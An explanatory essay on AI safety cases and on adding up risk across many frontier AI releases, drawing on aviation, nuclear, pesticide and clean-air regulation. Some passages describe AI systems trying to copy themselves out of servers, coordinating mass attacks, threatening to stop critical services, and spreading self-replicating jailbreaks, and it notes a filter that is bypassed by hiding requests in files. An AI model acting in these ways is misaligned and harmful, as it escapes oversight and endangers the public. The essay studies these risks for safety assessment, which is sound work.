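# Assessing many AI releases together, and proving the mitigation that safety cases rely on

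## What a safety case covers, and why many releases raise a further question

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since the 1960s, and the method later spread to oil platforms, railways, aviation and defence. Since 2024, researchers and some AI companies have adopted it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The developer typically prepares the case before a major decision, which for AI is usually a release. A release makes a model or system available to users, who may be customers or the developer's own staff.

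A safety case covers one system, but AI companies release many models a year. This raises the question of whether somebody should also assess the combined risk of releases that each passed on its own. A separate question is whether developers must document the protective measures a safety case relies on, such as a content filter, and whether anyone must check that they work. Courts and regulators in environmental, nuclear, aviation and chemical law have had to answer both questions for older technologies. Their answers do not bind AI developers, but they are examples of possible approaches.

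### A small example

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, such as a limit on the probability of some harm. The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which the claim holds. The argument breaks the objectives down into smaller claims, and the evidence (test results, audits, expert opinion) supports those claims. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Even a list of good tests is therefore not a safety case unless the developer explains why passing them makes the harm unlikely enough.

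In an invented example, a company wants to sell online access to a chat model for one year. The model can answer biology questions well enough to give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, so the company adds a filter, a smaller program that reads each request and draft answer and blocks those on this subject. The objective is that the model has less than a stated probability of helping anyone cause an event with 1,000 or more deaths during the year. The argument that the release meets this objective might rest on four claims.

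| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the model except through the company's own service | An outside security review of the servers |
| Every request and answer passes through the filter | Server records that compare traffic received with traffic filtered |
| The filter blocks nearly all attempts to get this help, including disguised ones | A report by hired testers who tried to get around it |
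| The little that slips through is not enough to complete the work | A review by biologists of the answers that the testers obtained |

If all four claims hold, the top claim follows with reasonable confidence. The filter is a mitigation, a measure meant to lower the probability or severity of harm, and the case relies on it as a premise. The company has already conceded that the model could help, so the top claim is unsupported without the filter. The filter can fail in two ways. It may be bad at recognising dangerous requests, or it may recognise them very well but not run on some of the traffic, such as requests from a new phone app that the engineers connected by another route. The share of traffic to which a mitigation actually applies is its coverage, which laboratory tests of the filter can't measure.

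Not every safety case depends this heavily on mitigation. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments into four families. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might cause the harm and shows that control measures such as monitoring prevent it. A trustworthiness argument rests on the model reliably behaving well even though it could do damage, and a deference argument rests on the judgement of AI advisors that have themselves earned trust. The invented case above is a control argument. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability to control arguments as models grow more powerful, and if they are right, more safety cases will depend on whether a mitigation works.

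Even an inability argument tends to rely on a mitigation somewhere. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case for a model open to anyone with a free account. Its objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Most of the evidence comes from tests showing that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities. But the scope section describes an AI assistant that watches for misuse and reports it to a member of staff, and it also includes assumptions about how well safeguards work. A reviewer who studied the argument and the test results closely but skimmed the scope could miss that the conclusion also depends on these safeguards.

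### From reactors to language models

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. This was part of a wider shift in regulation from prescribing designs to setting a goal and leaving the operator to show how its plant met it. The rationale was that fixed rules lag behind a fast-changing technology and that the operator knows its own plant best. Other British industries followed after their own disasters: the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987, the Clapham rail crash and the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988, and most recently the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which brought safety cases to high-rise housing. The definition most writers cite comes from a British defence standard.

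It is harder to say how well the method works. Habli and colleagues, who favour it, concede that industries adopt it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it helps. They also recall the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review of that loss drew attention to the known danger that writing a safety case can become paperwork with little effect on safety.

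Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in March 2024, and later that year Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators might use it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then made safety cases a research programme and built example cases using Clymer's categories. The paper also describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies.

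Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for mostly justifying a finished model at the moment of deployment. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case during design and maintain it until the system retires. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash would be a poor substitute. They warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. The criticism is somewhat harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who describe cases that developers update over a system's life. But it identifies a real weakness of any case tied to one date, since a company can switch off or alter a filter the week after.

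### Who approves a release

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. For most AI releases today, the developer is also the decision-maker. It decides under its own safety framework, a company-wide policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and lists the mitigations that apply above each threshold. The framework covers all of the company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one of them. But a company can apply the same framework to ten models one at a time without adding up their risks.

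No single comprehensive federal law governs AI in the United States, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms. Some states impose disclosure requirements. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists California's requirement, in force since January 2026, that large developers publish their frameworks and report critical incidents; a New York act that takes effect in January 2027; and yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028.

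The federal government's role is less clear. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before public release, with open questions about the review process, which models count and whether "voluntary" was the right word. A CNBC report from the same month, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said officials now chose which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. By mid-October the administration still had not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) had called it a de facto licensing system.

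Six large companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. It is unclear which agency will judge whether they keep such promises. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticises this gap, as well as the informal means by which officials can still hold back or withdraw a model. So the government has influence, perhaps a good deal, but the developer still formally decides whether to release a model. While the federal framework remains unpublished, the public cannot tell whether officials look at models one by one or together.

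### Fifty releases and one filter

Suppose several companies make fifty releases in a year, each with a safety case that a competent reviewer accepted. Twelve of the fifty rely on the same filter, which the companies buy from one supplier.

If all fifty cases are sound, meaning that the reasoning holds and every premise is true, including those about the filter, then each case establishes that one release stays under its limit. None of them addresses aggregate risk, the total risk from a set of releases over a stated period. How much that omission matters depends largely on the limit. At the one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues use for illustration, fifty releases add up to at most five in a million per year, which few people would think needs further discussion. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% per deployment period as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe.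 If fifty releases each used that allowance in full, and independently of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be close to 5%. Society might accept that risk, but in this example nobody has asked whether it would.

Risks from separate releases can also combine, as well as add up. A person whom one model refuses may get half of a task from a second model and the other half from a third, and neither half looks dangerous by itself. Someone reviewing a single safety case has no reason to test that combination. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that evaluations of individual systems might miss risks that arise when AI deployments interact with society, and it calls for analysis of how several AI systems and humans interact. It also notes that audits of this wider kind are not common.

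Clymer and colleagues partly anticipated this. Their safety case covers a "macrosystem", meaning all the AI systems a developer wishes to deploy, together with the supporting software and staff. The developer names the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting, splits the macrosystem into smaller subsystems and assesses each one alone. Finally, it looks for ways the subsystems could cause harm together. A company that followed this method would assess its own releases jointly, at least those running in the same period, but it would still treat other companies' releases as part of the surroundings.

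A developer may reply that its release makes hardly any difference because comparable models are already on the market. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds relative to a stated baseline. The claim may well be true, but if the fortieth developer's baseline is a world that already has thirty-nine releases, the calculation leaves out whatever risk those thirty-nine brought. A definition can have a similar effect. Clymer and colleagues say that a macrosystem causes a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. Read literally, this means that if two companies' models could each have given the decisive help, neither company's macrosystem caused the catastrophe.

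If the filter is not as described and never reads uploaded files, a user can get any request past it by putting the request in a file. All twelve safety cases then lose their main premise at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one flaw makes several systems or protections fail together. If all twelve companies relied on the supplier's own test report, their safety cases rested on the same test and were not independent assurances.

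Reading the cases carefully would probably not have exposed the flaw, since each argument is valid in form. Someone had to find it by sending the filter a file. This is an example of verification, which means checking, by test or inspection, that a mitigation exists, is switched on and works as claimed. A joint assessment would not have found the flaw by itself either. If an assessor added up twelve risk estimates that all took the filter's performance for granted, the total would be much too low. But verification alone is not enough, because even proof that the filter works perfectly would not show the combined risk of the fifty releases.

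### How much research looks at systems together

Researchers seem to have largely neglected collective safety, judging by one recent count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and found only six on the theme "Individual safety does not establish collective safety", the rarest of their fifteen.

The fifteen themes come from only 163 of the papers, those that engage seriously with the neighbouring field or combine the concerns of both. A language model coded those papers and grouped the codes into themes, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they did not check this step against an independent judgement. The figure of six measures only how seldom work across the divide between safety and ethics takes up collective safety. The field as a whole has not ignored the subject. In a separate exercise,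 one of the two authors labelled the whole collection by hand from titles and abstracts, and applied the label "Accumulative systemic risks" 114 times and "Miscoordination in multi-agent systems" 66 times.

The contrast with the question of proof is still large within the 163 papers. Between 62% and 74% of them, depending on how they relate to the other field, discuss how technical protections work only under certain conditions. The collective theme covers collusion between AI systems, coordination failures and correlated failures. The shared filter would count as a correlated failure, but the list does not include the summed risk of fifty separately approved releases.

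## How risk adds up across many releases

The estimate of close to 5% for fifty releases comes from a standard rule of probability. Suppose each release has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, or "failing" for short. It then avoids failure with probability 1 - p. If the failures are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n releases avoid failure is 1 - p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

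1 - (1 - p)^n

If each release has a 0.1% chance of failure, the example limit from Clymer and colleagues, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% for 100 releases and 63% for 1,000. Multiplying 0.1% by 1,000 would give 100%, which is too high because it counts an outcome with three failures three times. When the total is small, multiplying gives nearly the right answer.

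Few releases will be exactly at the limit. If 90 of the 100 releases each have a one in a million chance of failing and the other ten each have a 0.1% chance, the combined chance of a failure is about 1%, almost all of it from the ten. The combined risk therefore depends more on how many releases are risky than on how many there are in total.

### When releases fail together

The chance of at least one failure can be much lower if failures are not independent. If 100 releases each have a 0.1% chance of failing, but either all of them fail or none does, perhaps because they are near-copies of one system, then the chance of at least one failure is still 0.1%. It would be the same for 1,000 releases.

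Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all 100 releases share a flaw, such as a filter that never reads uploaded files. If the flaw exists, each release fails with probability 10%, and otherwise none fails. Each release on its own has a 0.1% chance of failing (1% times 10%), so each still meets the limit. But if the flaw exists, at least one of the 100 will almost certainly fail, so the overall chance of at least one failure is about 1%.

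| How the 100 failures are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | Less than 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Shared flaw | 1.0% | 0.98% | 0.1 |
| All fail together | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The expected number is the average over many repetitions of the same year. It is 100 times 0.1%, or 0.1, in every row, because averages add up the same way whether or not the failures are related. Dependence changes how the failures cluster. With independent failures, a year with any catastrophe nearly always has just one. With the shared flaw, no releases fail in 99 years out of 100, and about ten fail in the remaining year.

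Which pattern is worse depends on how many catastrophes society could recover from. If it couldn't recover from even one, only the chance of at least one matters, and for a given p, dependence lowers that chance across the 100 releases. If society could cope with one catastrophe but not with ten in the same year, the shared flaw is much worse than independence, even though it makes a catastrophe-free year more likely.

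An assessor who knows only that each of 100 releases is at 0.1% can say that the chance of at least one failure lies between 0.1% and 10%. The upper figure is the plain sum, and it holds for any kind of dependence. To narrow the range, the assessor has to know how the releases are related. Clymer and colleagues give the general rule for two events:

P(A or B) = 1 - [1 - P(A | not B)] × [1 - P(B)]

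Here P(A | not B) is the chance that A happens given that B does not. If two releases might share a flaw, B not failing is some evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, which lowers the chance of A. A safety case for A alone does not need to include P(A | not B).

Dependence has the opposite effect on the protective layers inside one release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes layering independent safeguards so that one can still prevent harm if another fails. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand, but if all three miss the same attacks, they would together still miss one in ten. A developer who multiplied the miss rates in the second case would get a figure a hundred times too low, and any total that used it would also be too low.

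### How likely is a shared flaw?

Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar models "monoculture". As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how far separate systems with shared components reject the same people. This work deals with decisions about individuals, not catastrophes, but the mechanism of a common component is the same.

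Many AI products share components. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says the three largest providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. It warns that a defect at one provider could affect thousands of insured businesses at once. The report argues for a bigger AI insurance market, so it isn't a neutral source, but insurers also lose money if they misjudge this kind of dependence.

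It is less clear how much models from different developers share flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar architecture and training on human feedback. The paper also notes signs that some answers had leaked into the training data.

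The raw correlation makes the models look more alike than they are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two people picked random numbers between 0 and 1 as their forecasts and half of the events happened, their errors would show a correlation of 0.75. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Different choices can change the conclusion drastically. The forecasting result therefore gives some reason to doubt that rival models fail independently, but it can't support a specific number like the 1% in the example.

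In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve staff writing in their own name, study fleets of AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Banks normally rely on diversification, since a loan book with thousands of unrelated borrowers has fairly predictable losses. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when agents share a model, the worst losses have a floor that enlarging the fleet does not lower. Similarly, if the fleet in the example grows from 100 releases to 10,000, there is still a 1% chance that about a tenth of them fail.

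They also drop the assumption that flaws are found by chance. An attacker chooses what to look for, and a flaw in a filter that protects a hundred products is worth more to them than a flaw in a filter that protects one. If the attacker's reward grows with the size of the fleet while the effort needed to find the flaw stays the same, the floor rises as the fleet grows. In the example, the chance that someone finds and uses the flaw would go up with every company that bought the filter. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and calibrating the model to real data remains an open problem, according to the paper.

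### More users, interacting systems and slow harm

The formula also works for conversations. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer once in 100 million conversations. Testers who try 100,000 conversations have only a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If the public holds 10 million conversations with the model, the chance of at least one such answer is 9.5%, and at 100 million it is 63%. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs too rare to turn up in tests but common enough to occur in use. They also point out that testers may put less effort into breaking a model's safeguards than its users do collectively.

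Aggregate risk can grow even if the model stays the same, for example when a company adds a phone app or sells the model in more countries. Staged release to small groups, one of the options that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, limits the number of conversations that take place before anyone has seen how the model behaves in use.

Systems can also affect one another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares a faulty transaction between two agents to a car crash, and a failure that spreads from one agent to many others, across companies, to a fire. Clymer and colleagues cite an experiment on this kind of spread. Researchers gave models a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety training, and designed it so that each affected model would try to pass it on. A jailbreak like this can spread exponentially. Nagaraj and Lee find a threshold that depends on how the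 agents are connected. As in an epidemic, an outbreak dies out if each affected agent passes the problem to fewer than one other on average, and it can spread through the fleet if the number is higher. Separating groups of agents helps limit the spread, as does using a variety of models, because an exploit that works on one model may not work on another.

People can also deliberately combine models that are each safe on their own.

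Tests of one system in isolation miss these joint harms, so the 10% ceiling for 100 releases is valid only if each 0.1% figure includes the added risk from the system being deployed alongside the others. If the releases use a hundred different filters instead of sharing one, they are less likely to all fail together, but it is more likely that at least one filter is bad.

Slow harm needs separate treatment because the formula doesn't apply to it. So far, each release was assumed to have a small chance of causing a very large harm, but a release may instead be certain to cause a small one. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by its size, for example billions of dollars in damage. If the threshold is one billion dollars and ten releases each cause 300 million dollars of damage, no release has caused a catastrophe. p is then zero for each release, and the formula returns zero despite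 a combined loss of three billion dollars.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this idea to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. Most writing about this risk describes a sudden and decisive event. Kasirzadeh also proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and lost jobs, gradually weaken the economy and political institutions until society collapses after a trigger it would have survived in a healthier state. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

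The climate analogy fits the structure of the problem, but climate science can measure the stock of gas in the air and estimate its effects, whereas Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040 and leaves the evaluation of critical thresholds to other work. Without at least a rough threshold, an assessor can't tell whether the next release uses up a thousandth of the remaining margin or a tenth. The hypothesis could still be right, but it is hard to use when deciding about a particular release.

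*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a more modest version, in which a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would approve them all. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep confirming the same view. The paper compares this to a social media feed, which can show someone a very narrow range of views even when every post is acceptable.

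Li and colleagues argue that accumulation is more than a count of small failures, because the order of interactions matters. A request for information may be more persuasive after trust has developed, and a later reply can correct an earlier mistake, so adding a fixed amount of harm per conversation won't give the right total. Repeated use may also do good, such as by helping people learn.

Li and colleagues collect mixed evidence. In one three-week study, repeated use of flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. A four-week trial found no significant effects from the kinds of chatbot use that researchers assigned. People in that trial who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy. Li and colleagues acknowledge all this and present social media as a guide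 to what researchers should measure. Their argument that approving replies one at a time can't establish that long use is safe seems logically right to me, whatever the studies eventually find.

### Adding up inside one company

Clymer and colleagues state the formula 1 - (1 - p)^n themselves and reject it as naive for the systems of a single developer. Their main reason is that developers react. If a company catches one AI system trying to copy itself out of its servers, it will watch all similar systems more closely or switch them off. They work through a strict version of this policy, in which the company withdraws all its systems after the first clear attempt at a catastrophe until reviewers approve the safety case again. What matters then is whether an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If attempts are independent of each other, that chance is:

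P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the company catches it 49% of the time, and it fails unnoticed the other 50%. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one is 1% divided by 50%, or 2%, however many attempts follow. If the company never reacted, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Clymer and colleagues caution that a system whose attempt goes unnoticed may learn how the controls work and do better next time. They suggest allowing for this by giving the system some failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

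To extend the assessment from single subsystems to the whole macrosystem, the developer lists strategies that work better for many systems than for one. Many systems might attack at once, before staff can respond to the first attack. Systems that run hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop working. Systems might also pool their knowledge to complete a task that none could complete alone. The developer then estimates whether its systems could carry out these strategies, for example by measuring how the quality of their research changes as the number working together rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Finally, it assesses whether they are likely to try, mostly by looking for causes that would make many systems misbehave at once.

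This is a serious method for a single company, though much of it is untested. Several parts of it stop working across companies. The reaction that cut the risk from 63% to 2% depends on one organisation seeing the failed attempt and having the power to switch everything off. If company A catches an attempt, company B's systems keep running unless A tells B and B acts on it. If five companies each face a 2% risk and never warn each other, their combined risk is 9.6%, assuming the risks are independent.

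Testing is difficult for a similar reason. A company can run 1,000 copies of its own model together, but it usually can't do so with a rival's unreleased model, and it can't monitor messages on a rival's servers. One argument Clymer and colleagues offer against infectious jailbreaks is that the systems have different weaknesses. A company could check this for its own systems, but checking it for the whole market would require access to every company's systems.

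Companies may not be adding up the risks of even a single model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers tend to accept or reject each type of risk separately in their safety frameworks, and often omit criteria for the total risk or leave them implicit. Adding up the risks is difficult partly because the harms are so different. For example, it is hard to say how much loss of privacy equals a given chance of a cyberattack. This problem is smaller for a set of releases if the assessor adds up only one kind of harm, such as deaths from pathogens.

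Some people inside the industry also see a limit to assessing models individually. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that wide use of AI can produce collective effects, such as monoculture and cascading failures, that nobody can predict from a single model. They recommend overseeing companies and agents' interactions as well as models, but do not offer a way to calculate the combined risk.

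### Why the total may be smaller than the sum

New models often replace old ones, so a company that makes twelve releases in a year may run only one model at a time. Its yearly risk should not be counted as if all twelve ran all year. If each model runs for a month, a limit of 0.1% per year of operation allows a total risk of 0.1% across the twelve, while a limit of 0.1% per release allows about 1.2%. Clymer and colleagues set their 0.1% limit per deployment period, so shorter periods would allow more risk per year unless the limit shrank with them. A limit on the yearly total, or risk budget, would avoid this.

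Replacement therefore reduces risks that end when the company switches the old model off, such as an agent making a disastrous mistake at work. It does much less about a dangerous recipe that a user already has, and nothing about a flaw in the old model's filter if the new model uses the same filter. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model, because people have downloaded it and run it on their own computers. Such a model may become more capable after release. Goemans and colleagues cite a small model that matched larger reasoning models once researchers found a better way to use extra computing power on each answer.

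A related reply is that releasing more models doesn't necessarily increase use. If the same people hold the same 10 million conversations with ten equally safe models instead of one, the chance of the one-in-100-million answer is still 9.5%. This is a good reply for accidents that depend on the volume of use, provided that the volume is stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. Spending is an imperfect measure of use, but growth that large is hard to explain by customers switching between models.

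Releasing more models can increase the risk of deliberate misuse, because a person looking for dangerous help can try another model when one refuses. Suppose that ten models have independent filters and each filter has a 1% chance of missing a particular disguised request. Someone who tries all ten has a 9.6% chance of getting an answer. If all ten use the same filter, the chance stays at 1%, because they all block the same requests. The shared filter is safer in this case until someone finds a flaw in it, which would then work on all ten models.

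The most ambitious reply is that AI also lowers risk. Goemans and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that found a software flaw previously unknown to anyone who could fix it. Defenders who find such flaws first can repair them, and a repair protects everyone who installs it, whichever model an attacker uses. So a release that helps defenders more than attackers could lower the total risk of cyberattacks. The offset is probably weaker for engineered pathogens, because although AI might speed up a vaccine, it would still arrive after the outbreak had started. Better defence against hackers also does little for a user whom an assistant has gradually persuaded to distrust everyone.

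Older risk management allows such trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if someone has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. A developer who relies on this principle needs to estimate both the added risk and the reduction for the same population and period. The defensive reply is therefore a claim about aggregate risk, and a safety case for one release can't support it unless it also covers the others.

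Nagaraj and Lee doubt that defensive gains last. In their model of an arms race, attackers and defenders both improve with AI. Detection becomes less valuable as attackers improve, so defenders must keep restoring its value, whereas removing a dangerous ability altogether works against attackers of any skill. They conclude that attackers increasingly have the advantage where the risks are worst. Their pessimism about detection rests partly on the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action in time. This is plausible for a payment that clears in milliseconds, but much less so for a biological attack that takes months to prepare, because police or a laboratory supplier may have many chances to intervene.

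## Setting one limit on total risk and dividing it

A risk budget is a limit on total risk that somebody divides among the activities that create the risk. The first step is to choose the total and the period it covers, for example a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. The approver can then give each activity a fixed share in advance, or keep a running balance and subtract the risk of each approved activity until nothing is left. Someone has to add up the approvals to keep a running balance, which is unnecessary with fixed shares as long as there are no more activities than shares.

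Regulators have used both methods for decades. Their schemes differ in who holds the total and what happens when it runs out, and some leave much less of it for late applicants than others do.

### Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour

Civil aviation uses fixed shares. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, traces the method to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. It concluded that systems on the new aircraft should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

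To check an aircraft against that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. It instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning failures or combinations of failures that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. It gave each condition an equal share:

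1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Aircraft makers still use this number. If a condition exceeds the limit, the maker has to change the design, even if other conditions are well below it. But nobody adds up the risk from all the conditions. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, would have three times the intended risk, and every condition would still pass. The FAA may also accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit. Real aircraft may be much safer than this, since many conditions are probably far below the limit. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because the safety achieved in service is still acceptable.

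Every new aircraft design gets the full set of shares, so early applicants can't crowd out later ones. But the total number of accidents has no limit. At one accident per 10 million flight hours, airlines would expect one accident a year if they flew 10 million hours in total, and five if they flew 50 million. Limiting AI risk per conversation or per release would have the same weakness.

The FAA requires more than meeting the number. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers must also check whether the failures they treat as independent in their calculations really are independent. When a company modifies an approved aircraft, it must at least determine how the change affects the existing safety assessment.

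### Nuclear power: one site, several reactors

British nuclear regulation sets a risk limit for each site. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle common in British safety law. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes these figures from *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the handbook that inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation use to judge safety cases.

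Koessler and colleagues quote these limits per plant, but the regulator's target covers accidents anywhere on a site, because a person who lives next to it bears the risk from all of it. This matters when a site has several reactors. If two reactors each impose a yearly risk of 6 in 100,000 on the same neighbour, each is within a limit of 1 in 10,000, but their combined risk of about 12 in 100,000 exceeds it.

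The regulator sets the target, and the site's operator has to show how the site compares with it. A safety report from EDF Energy on the UK EPR, a reactor design, adopts the regulator's targets as design objectives. It adds up the risk from three sources of radioactive release and compares the total with the target for a person off the site. An operator who wants to add a reactor can use only the part of the site's target that existing reactors have not used, so early plants can leave too little for later ones. Each site has its own target, so plants at one site do not restrict those at another, and the targets do not limit the number of sites.

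The Fukushima accident of 2011 showed that adding up the risks of individual reactors may not be enough. A single tsunami knocked out power to several reactors, and three of them melted down. Explosions at some units then hampered emergency work at others. An analysis that assumed each reactor would fail alone, with the whole site's staff free to deal with it, would have underestimated the risk from each one and therefore the total. The British review of the accident found no gaps in the scope or depth of the regulator's principles, but it did not establish that every operator's calculations covered several reactors failing at once. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition issued for consultation, has a chapter on the risk framework, so the targets may change.

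### Pesticides: the risk cup

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pesticides by dose, and doses are easier to add up than probabilities. Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the agency may allow pesticide residues on food only if it is reasonably certain that they will do no harm. It normally starts from a dose that caused little or no harm in animal tests and divides it by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. To protect children, the act requires the agency to divide by another ten, unless reliable data support a different factor. The resulting dose sets the size of the "risk cup", and every permitted use of the pesticide fills part of it.

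Suppose the cup holds 100 units. Residues on apples take up 40, drinking water 25 and lawn treatments 30, which leaves room for 5. If the maker now applies to use the pesticide on grapes, which would add 10, the EPA can't approve the application as it stands. The maker can give up another use, such as lawns, or supply better data. Better data can help because the EPA's first estimate of exposure often rests on cautious assumptions, for example that farmers treat the whole crop and that residues reach the legal maximum. If measurements show that apples account for only 20 units, the grapes fit. The maker therefore has a reason to reduce uncertainty, because it takes up room in the cup.

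The EPA defines "aggregate" exposure as exposure to one chemical by every route, including food, water and use around the home. It defines "cumulative" risk as the risk from several chemicals that harm the body in the same way, which the agency calls a common mechanism of toxicity. Aggregate risk across many AI releases is therefore closer to what the EPA calls cumulative risk.

Chemicals that cause harm through a common mechanism share one limit on total risk. The best-known group is the organophosphates, insecticides that block the same enzyme in the nervous system. In an assessment it completed in 2006, the EPA converted doses of each organophosphate into equivalent doses of one reference chemical so that it could add them. If a chemical is half as potent as the reference, two units of it count as one unit of the reference. The conversion is possible because the chemicals all cause the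 same kind of harm, and the agency has no similar way to add nerve damage to cancer.

The EPA controls the total, and established products have some advantage because they already count toward it when a newcomer applies. But approval did not give them a permanent right to their share. The 1996 act ordered the agency to reassess every existing residue limit within ten years, and makers lost or gave up many older uses in the process. In 2000, for example, the makers of chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate, agreed to end nearly all of its uses in homes.

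### Clean air: a fixed allowance that permits use up

The US Clean Air Act comes closest to a running balance. In areas where the air already meets national standards, the act limits how far pollution may rise above a baseline, and this permitted rise is called an increment. Congress set the increment for average yearly sulphur dioxide at 20 micrograms per cubic metre in most areas and at 2 in large national parks and similar places. Pollution already present at the baseline date does not count against the increment.

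A company that wants to build a large new plant must use a computer model to show that its emissions, together with others that already count against the increment, will stay within it. Suppose a first factory raises the concentration at some spot by 12 micrograms and a second by 5. A third factory that would add 6 can't get a permit, because the total would be 23, unless it cuts its own emissions or pays one of the others to make a reduction worth 3 micrograms at the same spot. The model has to repeat this sum at many places, since a plant's effect depends on the wind and the distance.

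State agencies usually issue the permits and track how much of the increment has been used. If an area exceeds its increment, the state has to revise its pollution plan to bring the level back down. Unless the state chooses another method, applicants draw on the increment in the order they apply, so early ones can leave too little for later plants, even if those are cleaner or more useful. A state can avoid this by reserving part of the increment for future projects, but it then has to turn down some plants while there is still room for them.

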